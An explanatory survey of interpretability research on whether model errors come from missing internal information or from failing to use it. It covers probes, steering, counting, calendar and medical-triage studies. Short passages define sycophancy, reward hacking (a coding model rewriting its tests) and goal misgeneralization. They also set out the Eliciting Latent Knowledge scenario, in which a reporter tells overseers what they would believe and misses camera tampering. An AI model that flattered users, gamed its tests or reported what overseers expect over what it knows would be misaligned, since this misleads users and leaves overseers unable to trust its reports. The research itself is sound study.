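# Representation failures and readout failures in AI alignment

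## Information a model lacks and information it fails to use

A representation failure is an error an AI system makes because its internal state lacks the information it needed. A readout failure is an error it makes even though the information is present, because later computation ignores or overrides it. The two failures look the same from the outside, but the distinction matters to people trying to find out why a model states falsehoods, flatters its users, cheats on tasks or pursues a goal nobody intended.

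In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. It may never have learned who makes the bus, perhaps because its training text hardly mentioned it, or it may have learned this but the association with BMW's engine overrode it when the model answered. To find out, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a proposed answer is right. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo", which they also counted as correct, second, above all four wrong candidates. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it did sometimes produce "Volvo".

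This suggests that the model had the fact but doesn't prove it. The classifier used activity recorded while the model processed the question and a candidate answer together, so it tested recognition rather than recall. A classifier that had only learned to prefer answers sharing a word with the question would also have ranked the same two names highest.

### From text to activations to words

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the lists from the layer before, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds its own result. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, and they change with every input. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how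 each layer transforms its input. They are set during training and stay fixed from one input to the next. What the model has learned about buses in general is in its parameters, while what it has computed about this particular question is in its activations.

After the last layer, the model uses one list of numbers, *h*, to determine the next token. It also has a list *w* for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies *h* and *w* number by number and adds up the results, which is written *h · w*. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) focuses on the margin, which is the score of the right token minus the score of its strongest rival. If the right token is "Volvo" and it scores 8 while "BMW" scores 9, a model that always picks the top token outputs BMW,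 even though its activations contain plenty of support for Volvo.

Developers set the parameters in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers can also have people or programs grade the model's outputs, then adjust the parameters to make highly graded outputs more common. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve.

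### Probes, causal tests and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used probes on prompts that assigned one-word tasks to six names, added some distracting text, and then asked for the task belonging to one of the names. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, got 272 of 400 prompts wrong at the end of its pretraining. On 225 of those 272, the probe picked the right word from the model's activations. Guessing among the six would have got about 45 right, so the right word was decodable, meaning that a probe could recover it.

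Decodable information may still play no part in the model's answer. Checking this requires a causal test, in which researchers change or delete part of the activations and see whether the output changes. Ruscio and Thompson, for example, found pairs of prompts that asked for the same fact in different formats, one of which the model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. When they copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, support for the right answer carried over.

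Steering is adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. The activations *h* become *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction and *α* sets the size of the push. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed from the word the model was about to output towards the word the probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 errors in the fully pretrained Pythia-1.4B, against 21 for a random push of the same size, and raised accuracy over all 400 prompts from 32% to 75%. At an early stage of pretraining, the same method slightly lowered accuracy. Steering is better evidence than a probe alone, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues, because it involves an intervention. But it shows only that the output responds to a push, and the unmodified model may reach its answers in another way.

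### What counts as present

The definition of a readout failure depends on what it means for information to be "present". *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) separates three properties. A state encodes a fact if it carries any information about the fact. The fact is decodable if a readout of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers it to within a stated error. The model uses the fact if an intervention that changes the fact changes the output. The paper proves that encoding does not guarantee decodability, and that decodability does not guarantee use. For example, a state that keeps only the square of a number carries information about the number, but no readout can recover its sign.

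When researchers say that information is "present" in a model, they nearly always mean that the probe they tried could decode it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, since another type of probe might have decoded it.

A successful probe also needs a baseline for comparison. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, contains examples of both failures in one model. The model had a readout failure in detecting whether a machine had a fault. A probe scored 0.83 on this task, but the model's own answers scored 0.37 because it reported an anomaly every time. The probe also outscored the model on identifying the kind of fault, by 0.49 to 0.13, but this was a representation failure. A probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random parameters, scored 0.52, so training had given the model no usable representation of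 fault types. The probe on the untrained copy also did as well as the one on the trained model at detecting whether there was a fault, so that information was already in the sensor readings and the model's layers only had to pass it on.

Psychologists met the same problem with human memory. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) read word lists to 929 high-school students. Each word followed the name of its category, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". At the test, half the students saw the category names again and half saw blank lines. On the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, the students with cues recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. Both groups had learned the list under identical conditions, so the difference could not come from what they had stored. Lucky guesses from the category names explained very little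 of the difference. Tulving and Pearlstone called the stored words available and the recalled ones accessible, and concluded that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible. The experiment by Ruscio and Thompson uses similar logic. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the wording of the prompt, and the model then gives an answer that was missing before.

### Where the information goes missing

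Information can be missing from the training data or the grading signal, from the model's internal state, or from the step between internal state and output. If the training data never mention a fact, the model usually has no way to represent it, which is a representation failure. A gap in the grading signal can leave the model with an accurate internal representation but train it to report something else.

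Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system chooses plans whose footage looks good to them. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. So the system's developers would like to add a second part, a reporter, and fine-tune it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

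People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two very different reporters score equally well. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. If thieves hack the camera and take the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Worse, if a person has labelled a training example wrongly, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. A developer who ended up with the human simulator would have a readout failure inside the model, caused by information missing from the grades.

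The Alignment Research Center, which devised the thought experiment, later ran a contest for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals. These are worst-case arguments, so they show that a method could fail but not how often it would. An experiment on a milder version of the problem had better results. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer anyway. The researchers had created this readout failure themselves, so they knew its cause.

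Where a model's internal state ends and its output begins is partly a matter of choice, because one layer's output is the next layer's input. Suppose a model gets a fact wrong, and a probe can decode the fact at layer 10 but no probe can decode it at layer 14. The error is a readout failure relative to layer 10, because later computation dropped the fact, and a representation failure relative to layer 14, because the remaining layers never received it. Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers need to specify the layer when they diagnose the error.

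One sensible place to measure is the final state, just before the model computes its scores. *RepProbe* (2026), a study of whether video models can count repeated actions, trained a linear probe on this state. The model's output step is also linear, so the probe had no extra capacity, yet it recovered the count far more accurately than the model's answers did.

A model's scores can contain enough information to identify the correct answer even when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a case with two possible answers, 0 and 1, in which the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. Answer 0 always scores highest, so the model is wrong whenever 1 is correct, but the correct answer can always be worked out from answer 1's score. The information is lost only when the model picks the highest-scoring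 answer. Real models may sometimes behave this way. On prompts that the fully pretrained Pythia model had got wrong, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a decoder of its final state with a decoder of its scores and detected no advantage for the final state. They had only 193 such errors and little training data for the decoders, so they could have missed a modest difference.

### Four kinds of error and their possible repairs

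A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, though usage varies. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 frameworks for the term, and itself applies the term to every kind of model error. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, as when a model abandons a correct answer because the user doubts it. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. A coding model might rewrite the tests that its program is supposed to pass. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A delivery robot trained only in buildings with the reception desk beside the front door might learn to head for the front door instead of the desk. All four terms describe behaviour without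 specifying whether a representation failure or a readout failure produced it.

Knowing whether a model lacks information or fails to use it may help in choosing a fix. If the information is missing, the natural remedy is new data. If the model has the information but does not use it, more of the same data looks wasteful, and a changed training objective, steering or more reasoning time looks better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make this argument about factual errors. They recommend larger models or wider data for facts that a model never stored, and changes to later training for facts that it stored but cannot recall. They also found that letting models work through intermediate steps before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation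 Between Representations and Outputs*, likewise holds that the two failures need different interventions.

This pairing of failures with repairs is still a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds neatly. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them much less often. More text about a rare fact might therefore improve recall as well as storage, in which case new data would repair a readout failure. The diamond vault poses a similar difficulty, because the unused information stays unused until somebody finds a better source of grades. Changing the activations directly can also achieve less than it first appears to. Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right first token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models they studied, this made the right token the top-ranked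 one in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

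## Counting and calendar dates: showing that information is present and unused

A model may get a fact wrong because its training text never contained it. Counting tasks rule out this explanation, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave language models short passages and asked how many of something, such as cats, each passage mentioned. When restricted to the digits 1 to 9, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B picked the right one 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

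A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, did far better on the same model. Garcia's probe accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true count, and rounding its estimate to the nearest whole number gave the right answer on 98.7% of test prompts. A probe trained on shuffled counts predicted nothing, so the result did not come from memorizing training examples.

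### How a count can miss the output

A token's score is *h · w*, where *h* is the model's final state and *w* is the token's row of the output matrix. Information stored along a direction in *h* affects the score only if *w* has a nonzero component in that direction.

Suppose a model's final state is just two numbers, *h* = (1, *n*), where *n* is the number of cats. The output row for "3" is (0.9, 0) and the row for "7" is (0.6, 0). Multiplying each row by *h* and adding gives "3" a score of 0.9 and "7" a score of 0.6 for any number of cats, so the model always ranks "3" higher. A probe with weights (0, 1) still recovers *n* exactly. The probe's direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to both rows, so its cosine with each is 0, whereas two directions that coincide have a cosine of 1.

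Changing the rows can fix this model without changing its state. Suppose the row for "3" is (−4.5, 3) and the row for "7" is (−24.5, 7). With seven cats, "3" scores −4.5 + 21 = 16.5 and "7" scores −24.5 + 49 = 24.5, so the model outputs "7". With three cats, "3" scores 4.5 and "7" scores −3.5, so the model outputs "3".

In the real models, the absolute cosine between the direction of Garcia's count probe and the digit rows was at most 0.032. A value this small is unremarkable on its own, because two random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional state have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. It is more informative to compare the count probe with a probe for the token the model was about to output, whose cosine was 3.3 times as high.

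Near-orthogonality is not enough to explain why the model fails, though. On counting questions in ordinary prose, the cosine was just as small (0.015), yet Qwen3-8B picked the right digit 88.7% of the time. The count must have reached the output by some route other than the probe's direction. Work on arithmetic shows that a model can hold numbers both in directions that the digit rows can read and in directions that they cannot. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) splits a set of directions that affect a model's numerical answers into nine readable dimensions and 13 unreadable ones. The unreadable dimensions also preserve the relations between numbers.

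### Rewriting nine rows or retraining attention

Garcia tried two main repairs on Qwen3-8B. One retrained only the nine output rows for the digits, which hold 36,864 parameters. The other used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original parameters and training small matrices added to them. Garcia applied LoRA to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and trained 7.67 million parameters.

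| Qwen3-8B, counting items in a passage | Choosing among nine digits | Choosing among all tokens | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on attention | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The nine-row repair is another probe. Training nine rows to pick the right digit while the state is frozen amounts to fitting a nine-way linear classifier to the final state, much like retraining only the last layer of an image classifier. The repair's success confirms that the final state contains much information about the count, but it doesn't show why the original rows failed to use it.

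Qwen3-8B's complete failure in free writing has a separate cause. The model has about 152,000 tokens, and its digit rows are shorter than average, so spaces, line breaks and punctuation tend to outscore them. When Garcia restricted the repaired model to digits, it got 59.2% right. Tripling the length of the digit rows, without changing their directions, raised the unmodified model's accuracy over all tokens from 0% to 26.5%, about what it scored in that test when restricted to digits. So the unmodified model was scoring wrong digits above the right one and non-digit tokens above both. The 60.3% in the table comes from rows that Garcia trained to outscore every other token.

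LoRA on attention also worked in free writing. After this training, the correct digit's median rank among all tokens at the last layer improved from about 56,000 to 1, while the direction of the count probe at layer 2 hardly changed. Garcia concludes that the model encodes the count early and then fails to route it to the output. But a smaller comparison, with one training run per method, weakens the case that the fault lies specifically in attention. LoRA on the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, reached 96.0% in free writing, against 63.5% for LoRA on attention. Training millions of new parameters might also teach the model a new way to count instead of connecting the count it already had to the output.

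### Two accounts of where counting breaks

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning both find that the count survives inside the model, but they give different explanations for the failure. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues followed single-digit counts from input to output in six models. They found the count intact in the final layer, but the digits' part of the output matrix was orthogonal to it. A LoRA correction to the output matrix, covering about 0.001% of the parameters, raised accuracy by up to 80%.

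Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, studied two models with around 30 billion parameters and found that the internal states themselves were degraded. States for small counts were well separated, but those for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together and became unstable near the output. Suppressing some late feed-forward blocks improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without reducing it on small counts. A probe could still recover the count on prompts that the models got wrong.

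Both accounts may be right about the models and counts they cover. If only the output rows are at fault, replacing them should be enough. If late layers make the states for different counts nearly the same, new rows would have to separate those states, and preventing the compression is the better repair. If two counts end up with exactly the same final state, the error is a representation failure at the last layer, even though an earlier layer represented the count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that different model families produce different characteristic wrong numbers on identical prompts, which is a reason to expect several causes.

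### Information in the state and in the scores

In the two-number model, the digit scores are the same for every count, so they contain no information about it. Ravulapalli and Chadha use an identity from information theory to separate this case from one in which the scores determine the answer and the model still gets it wrong:

*I*(*Z*; *R* | *S*) = *H*(*Z* | *S*) − *H*(*Z* | *R*)

*Z* is the correct answer, *R* is the model's final state just before the output step, and *S* is the list of scores for the candidate answers. *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the correct answer, in bits, that remains for an ideal decoder given the scores, and *H*(*Z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains given the state. The left side, *I*(*Z*; *R* | *S*), is the information about the answer that is in the state but not in the scores. It can't be negative, because the model computes *S* from *R*, so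 an ideal decoder given the state can work out anything it could work out from the scores.

Suppose three cats and seven cats are equally likely, which gives one bit of uncertainty. With the two-number model's original rows, *H*(*Z* | *R*) is 0 and *H*(*Z* | *S*) is 1, so the output step loses the whole bit. With the new rows, both are 0, so the output step loses nothing.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's model that always answers 0 shows why errors alone can't reveal such a loss. In this notation, *R* equals *Z* and the scores are *S* = (0, *Z* − 2). The state and the scores each determine the correct answer, so both terms on the right are 0 and the loss is 0. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make the model right every time. But a probe of *R* is right on every input the model gets wrong, so someone comparing the probe with the model's answers would wrongly conclude that the output rows had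 dropped the information.

The result depends on which scores *S* includes. Qwen3-8B computes about 152,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so the full list will generally determine the state exactly. Information can be lost only if *S* is a shorter list, such as the nine digit scores. For counting, the relevant test is whether a decoder given those nine scores does worse than one given the state.

Such comparisons need a lot of data. When Ravulapalli and Chadha ran one on Pythia-1.4B early in pretraining, the decoder of the scores had a much lower error on the model's mistakes than the decoder of the state. Over a full set of trials, an ideal decoder of the state can never do worse than a decoder of the scores. This guarantee doesn't extend to the mistakes alone, but most trials at that stage were mistakes, so the state decoder was probably poorly fitted. It had only 20 training examples for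 each possible answer.

### A date probe that the model can do without

*When and How Long?* (2026) shows that an accurate probe can find a direction the model doesn't need. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd, and it got 42% right. They placed the days of the year on a circle, so that December 31st sits next to January 1st, and trained a linear probe to predict a date's sine and cosine. At layer 1, the probe accounted for 98% of the variation in these values.

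They then deleted the probe's directions while the model ran. Deleting a direction *u* of length 1 from a state *h* means replacing *h* with *h* − (*h · u*)*u*, which has no component along *u*. Deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, no more than deleting random directions did. Deleting a different four-dimensional subspace (all combinations of four directions) in the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

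Fadnavis and colleagues found this subspace with a version of Distributed Alignment Search. The method starts with four orthogonal directions, deletes them on every run of the model and measures the effect on its answers. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions while the model's parameters stay fixed. Fadnavis and colleagues define the target as the subspace whose deletion changes the output most. They describe the training step as minimizing the model's error, which would select directions that can be deleted harmlessly, but the result fits only a search for directions whose deletion does damage.

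A probe's direction depends on how the activations vary with the date, whereas the directions found by a search like this depend on how strongly the output responds to changes in the activations. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that the two coincide only in special cases. In Gemma they were 88 degrees apart, about the same as random subspaces of the same size, which average 88.3 degrees. The pattern held in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It also held for single-digit addition, where the probe was perfectly accurate, but deleting its directions did not reduce the model's accuracy, while deleting the subspace found by the search reduced it by 68 points.

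It is less clear what the four-dimensional subspace represents. A search for directions whose deletion does damage will find some, whether or not they carry dates. The damage was fairly specific to calendar questions, at 12.6 times the average damage on 240 unrelated prompts. But when the researchers broke the activations at that layer into interpretable components, the ones aligned with the subspace responded to forms of the verb "to be". The deletion may have disrupted how the model processes the question without affecting its representation of the dates.

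Searching for a large effect can also exaggerate it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the state changes along one direction and the output depends on another, at an angle *θ* to the first. A learned direction halfway between them appears to have an effect proportional to cos²(*θ*/2), while the true effect is proportional to cos *θ*. At 60 degrees, these values are 0.75 and 0.5, and at 88 degrees the apparent effect is about fifteen times the true one. The calculation concerns moving a state along a direction, so it doesn't directly apply to deletion, but the date search may have exaggerated its effect in a similar way.

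### Why deleting a direction may leave the information behind

Working out the number of days between two dates requires using the dates, and Gemma was right 42% of the time. It must therefore have used the dates even though the deletion was harmless, which means it had access to them in some other form.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why deleting a probe's direction can't establish whether a model needs the information, using a state that holds the same value twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). Suppose the probe uses the first copy. Deleting its direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe recovers *y* from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if it relied on the first copy, even though *y* is still present, and stays the same if it relied on the second, even though it needs *y*.

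Jiang trained small models on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd number of 1s. After a probe's direction was deleted, a newly trained probe matched the first one's accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then repeated the process, deleting each new probe's direction until no linear probe beat chance or a fixed limit was reached. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 4%, which showed that the models depended on information that had looked unused. Similarly, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a retrained probe identified a prompt's language more than 99.7% of the time after the directions estimated to carry it were deleted.

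Fadnavis and colleagues partly answer this objection. They also tried LEACE, a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to predict a given quantity, and accuracy again didn't change. But erasing whatever predicts a date's sine and cosine may not erase the whole date. If a state has a separate number for each month, ten other dimensions remain, and those are enough to distinguish the months.

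Deleting a probe's direction sometimes changes behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting a truth probe's direction flipped a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), deleting probe directions in a model that solves Sudokus and mazes had about as little effect as deleting random ones. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect in each case, comparing it with a random deletion of the same size and using a new probe to check what the deletion removed.

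### Controls for a claim of readout failure

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can recover from the input alone. A date probe on Pythia-1.4B with random parameters already accounted for 95.6% of the variation, because the dates are in the prompt and a random network preserves enough information about them for a probe to find. The date probe is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

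Probes can also pick up surface features of the prompts. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to tell three kinds of reasoning apart, and at one layer they succeeded every time. The three sets of prompts also differed in format, and that difference explained the whole result. Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only the text can reveal this problem. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's long solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The probe scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier using only text features, such as sentence lengths and signs of backtracking, scored 0.77 for the larger of the two models studied.

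A claim about errors also needs a probe that works on those errors. Suppose a model and a probe each get 950 of 1,000 prompts right. If the probe fails on the same 50 prompts as the model, it gives no evidence of a readout failure. Subhnil and colleagues' probe was well calibrated overall, but it rated 81% of one type of failed solution as more likely right than wrong. In these solutions, the model could still have reached the right answer until a particular step ruined its chances. A probe trained differently on the same activations reversed which of two types of failure scored higher, so even a trend across errors can depend on the choice of probe.

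The last requirement is a causal test, and a complete case exists for very small models. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained models with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters to answer questions about two objects, such as the shape of the one on the right. The objects had only 256 possible combinations of colour and shape, so Ootani could test every input and confirm that each one determined the answer. The models failed on a type of question held out of training. Those that received the scene as words had lost the answer by the position where they computed their output, a representation failure at that point. Those that received it as numerical codes still had the answer in decodable form, but changing the input showed that their output depended more on the wrong object than on the right one. No comparable case exists for a large language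 model, where no one can test every input.

### States that matter although probes miss them

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the model lacks the information. In one of Jiang's runs, after 23 directions were deleted, a new probe scored 51.4% on a two-way choice, barely above chance, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The deletion was at the model's last layer, where little computation remained, so the probe may have missed a faint signal that the output step could still use.

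A state in an earlier layer can be useful even if the answer can't be linearly decoded from it. Suppose the state stores two bits, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No linear probe gets all four combinations right, but a later layer can easily compute the answer. If it does, deleting either bit would change the model's behaviour.

A probe's results also depend on the examples used to train it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe trained on one kind of context failed in another, while a probe trained on both recovered the truth every time. Judged by the first probe alone, the model would have seemed to lose track of the truth. The second probe's perfect accuracy still didn't show that the model used that information. In a version of the model that gave no truthful answers on its own, small pushes along the second probe's direction produced none in 1,000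 trials at any strength tested.

Steering with a probe also reproduces the probe's mistakes. At step 8,000 of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the answer their probe had decoded and fixed 56 of 298 errors. Pushing equally hard towards the true answer fixed 239. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the whole difference comes from cases where the probe decoded the wrong word. The probe-guided pushes alone would have suggested that the layer had little influence on the output.

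### Why readout can lag behind representation

Models can take longer to learn their output rows than to learn the states those rows act on. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At step 1,000 of 143,000, the model scored "is" above "are". When the researchers kept the same final state but swapped in the output rows from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The state at step 1,000 already contained the information needed to pick the right verb, but the output rows at that step did not yet turn it into the right score.

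Between two points in training, a token's score changes by

Δ(*h · w*) = Δ*h · w* + *h ·* Δ*w* + Δ*h ·* Δ*w*

The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the row and the third from both together. The model's answers show only the total, so a sudden improvement may mean that the model has learned something new or that its rows have started to read out information its states already contained. In Pythia, the rows reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. By then, probes could already decode information that the model's outputs did not show. The controls were probes trained on an untrained network, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers.

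To test whether slow-learning rows cause the gap, He and colleagues trained three small models from the same starting point, changing only how fast the output rows learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner and had little effect on the models' final performance. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

This lag occurs early in training, whereas counting fails in finished models. Garcia attributes the counting failure to how the digit rows are trained. Whenever a digit is the correct next token, training moves its row towards the current state. Most digits in ordinary text appear in places such as dates and numbered lists, so the rows end up in directions that suit those uses and have little to do with counts. Further training of the digit rows on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 left the cosine almost unchanged and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%.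 Training them on counting examples nearly quadrupled the cosine and raised accuracy to 51.5%. The model already had the count, so this was a readout failure, which new data partly repaired only when it showed digits being used to report counts.

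## Medical triage: strong internal signals and weak corrections

Unlike counting, sorting patients by urgency takes judgement, and a missed case can be fatal. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared four ways of correcting a model's misses by changing its internal activity. They used 400 short patient cases, of which physicians judged 144 to contain a hazard requiring action and 256 to be benign. The hazards included anaphylaxis, drug interactions and privacy problems.

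The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B, which wrote a free-text reply to each case. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and correctly did not flag 216 of the 256 benign cases (84%). A linear probe on its activations at layer 23 did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, counting ties as half. Suppose a probe gives two hazards scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign cases scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The hazard scores higher in three of the four hazard-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

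The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and Qwen's replies classified 70% correctly. This large gap in accuracy is a fairer comparison than the gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report between the model's knowledge and its behavior. They subtract 45%, the share of hazards detected, from 98.2%, the share of pairs ranked correctly, so the difference has no clear meaning.

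### What the four corrections fixed and broke

The first correction used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that people can set by hand. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. The second correction used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of many features, with only a few meant to be active at once. The researchers raised 20 hazard-related features in Qwen to the levels typical of detected hazards.

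The third and fourth corrections were nearly identical. Both subtracted Qwen's average state on missed hazards from its average state on detected ones, scaled the difference to length 1 and added a multiple of it while the model ran. One, called "activation patching", did this at layer 22, and the other did it at layer 23.

| Change to the model | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
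| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 push, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 push, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 push, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
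| Qwen: layer 23 push, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. In Qwen, raising the hazard features changed no outcomes, and neither did raising random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The edit might also have been too small, or might never have reached the model. A positive control, an edit already known to change the output, would have helped rule this out.

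The strongest push tried at layer 23, strength 10, gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detections, but it left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The net gain was 0 at strength 1 and 10 at strength 5, so a push stronger than 10 might have corrected more. At strength 5, a push in a random direction corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections, so the direction mattered. The researchers ran out of computing time before completing the random comparison at strength 10.

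The reported steering results cover only the 144 hazards. Steering that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often in all cases would correct some misses but cause more false alarms among the 256 benign cases. Without the false-alarm rate, the 19 corrections don't show that Qwen became better at telling hazards from benign cases.

### Does the probe show that the model "knows"?

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it, which would make the misses readout failures. However, hazards appeared in 132 of the 200 cases that a physician wrote for research but in only 12 of the other 200, which were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physician's cases and the real messages probably differ in length, spelling and style, so a probe could do well by telling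 the two sources apart.

How well is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier gives every written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case. The hazard scores higher in 132 × 188 = 24,816 of them, where it is a written case and the benign case is a real message. The scores tie in 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs, where both come from the same source. The AUROC is therefore

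(24,816 + ½ × 11,232) / 36,864 ≈ 0.83

with no medical knowledge at all. A rule that calls every written case a hazard is right on 320 of the 400 cases, or 80%, which beats Qwen's 70%. It also catches 70 of the 79 hazards that Qwen missed.

The source of the messages can't explain the whole result, though. An AUROC of 0.982 means that fewer than 700 pairs are in the wrong order. Even if all of them fell within the written half, which has 8,976 pairs, the AUROC there would be at least about 0.92. The same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.69 for the real messages, which contain 12 hazards.

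The remaining signal may come largely from vocabulary. The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest layer measured, and its lowest value was 0.954, at layer 3. The probe's input was the average of the activations over all tokens in the prompt. In the first layers, this average is close to a count of the words in the prompt, and words such as "overdose" or "pregnant" could reveal many hazards. Word counts alone might recover most of the same information.

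The size of the gap also depends on the program that read the replies. Qwen often gave its advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't count. A refined version raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%, so at least 40 of the 79 misses were replies that it accepts. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. A set of written instructions made a strong model put a worksheet in its answer field, and the scoring accepted only 13.6% of its responses, although 74.1% contained a correct answer.

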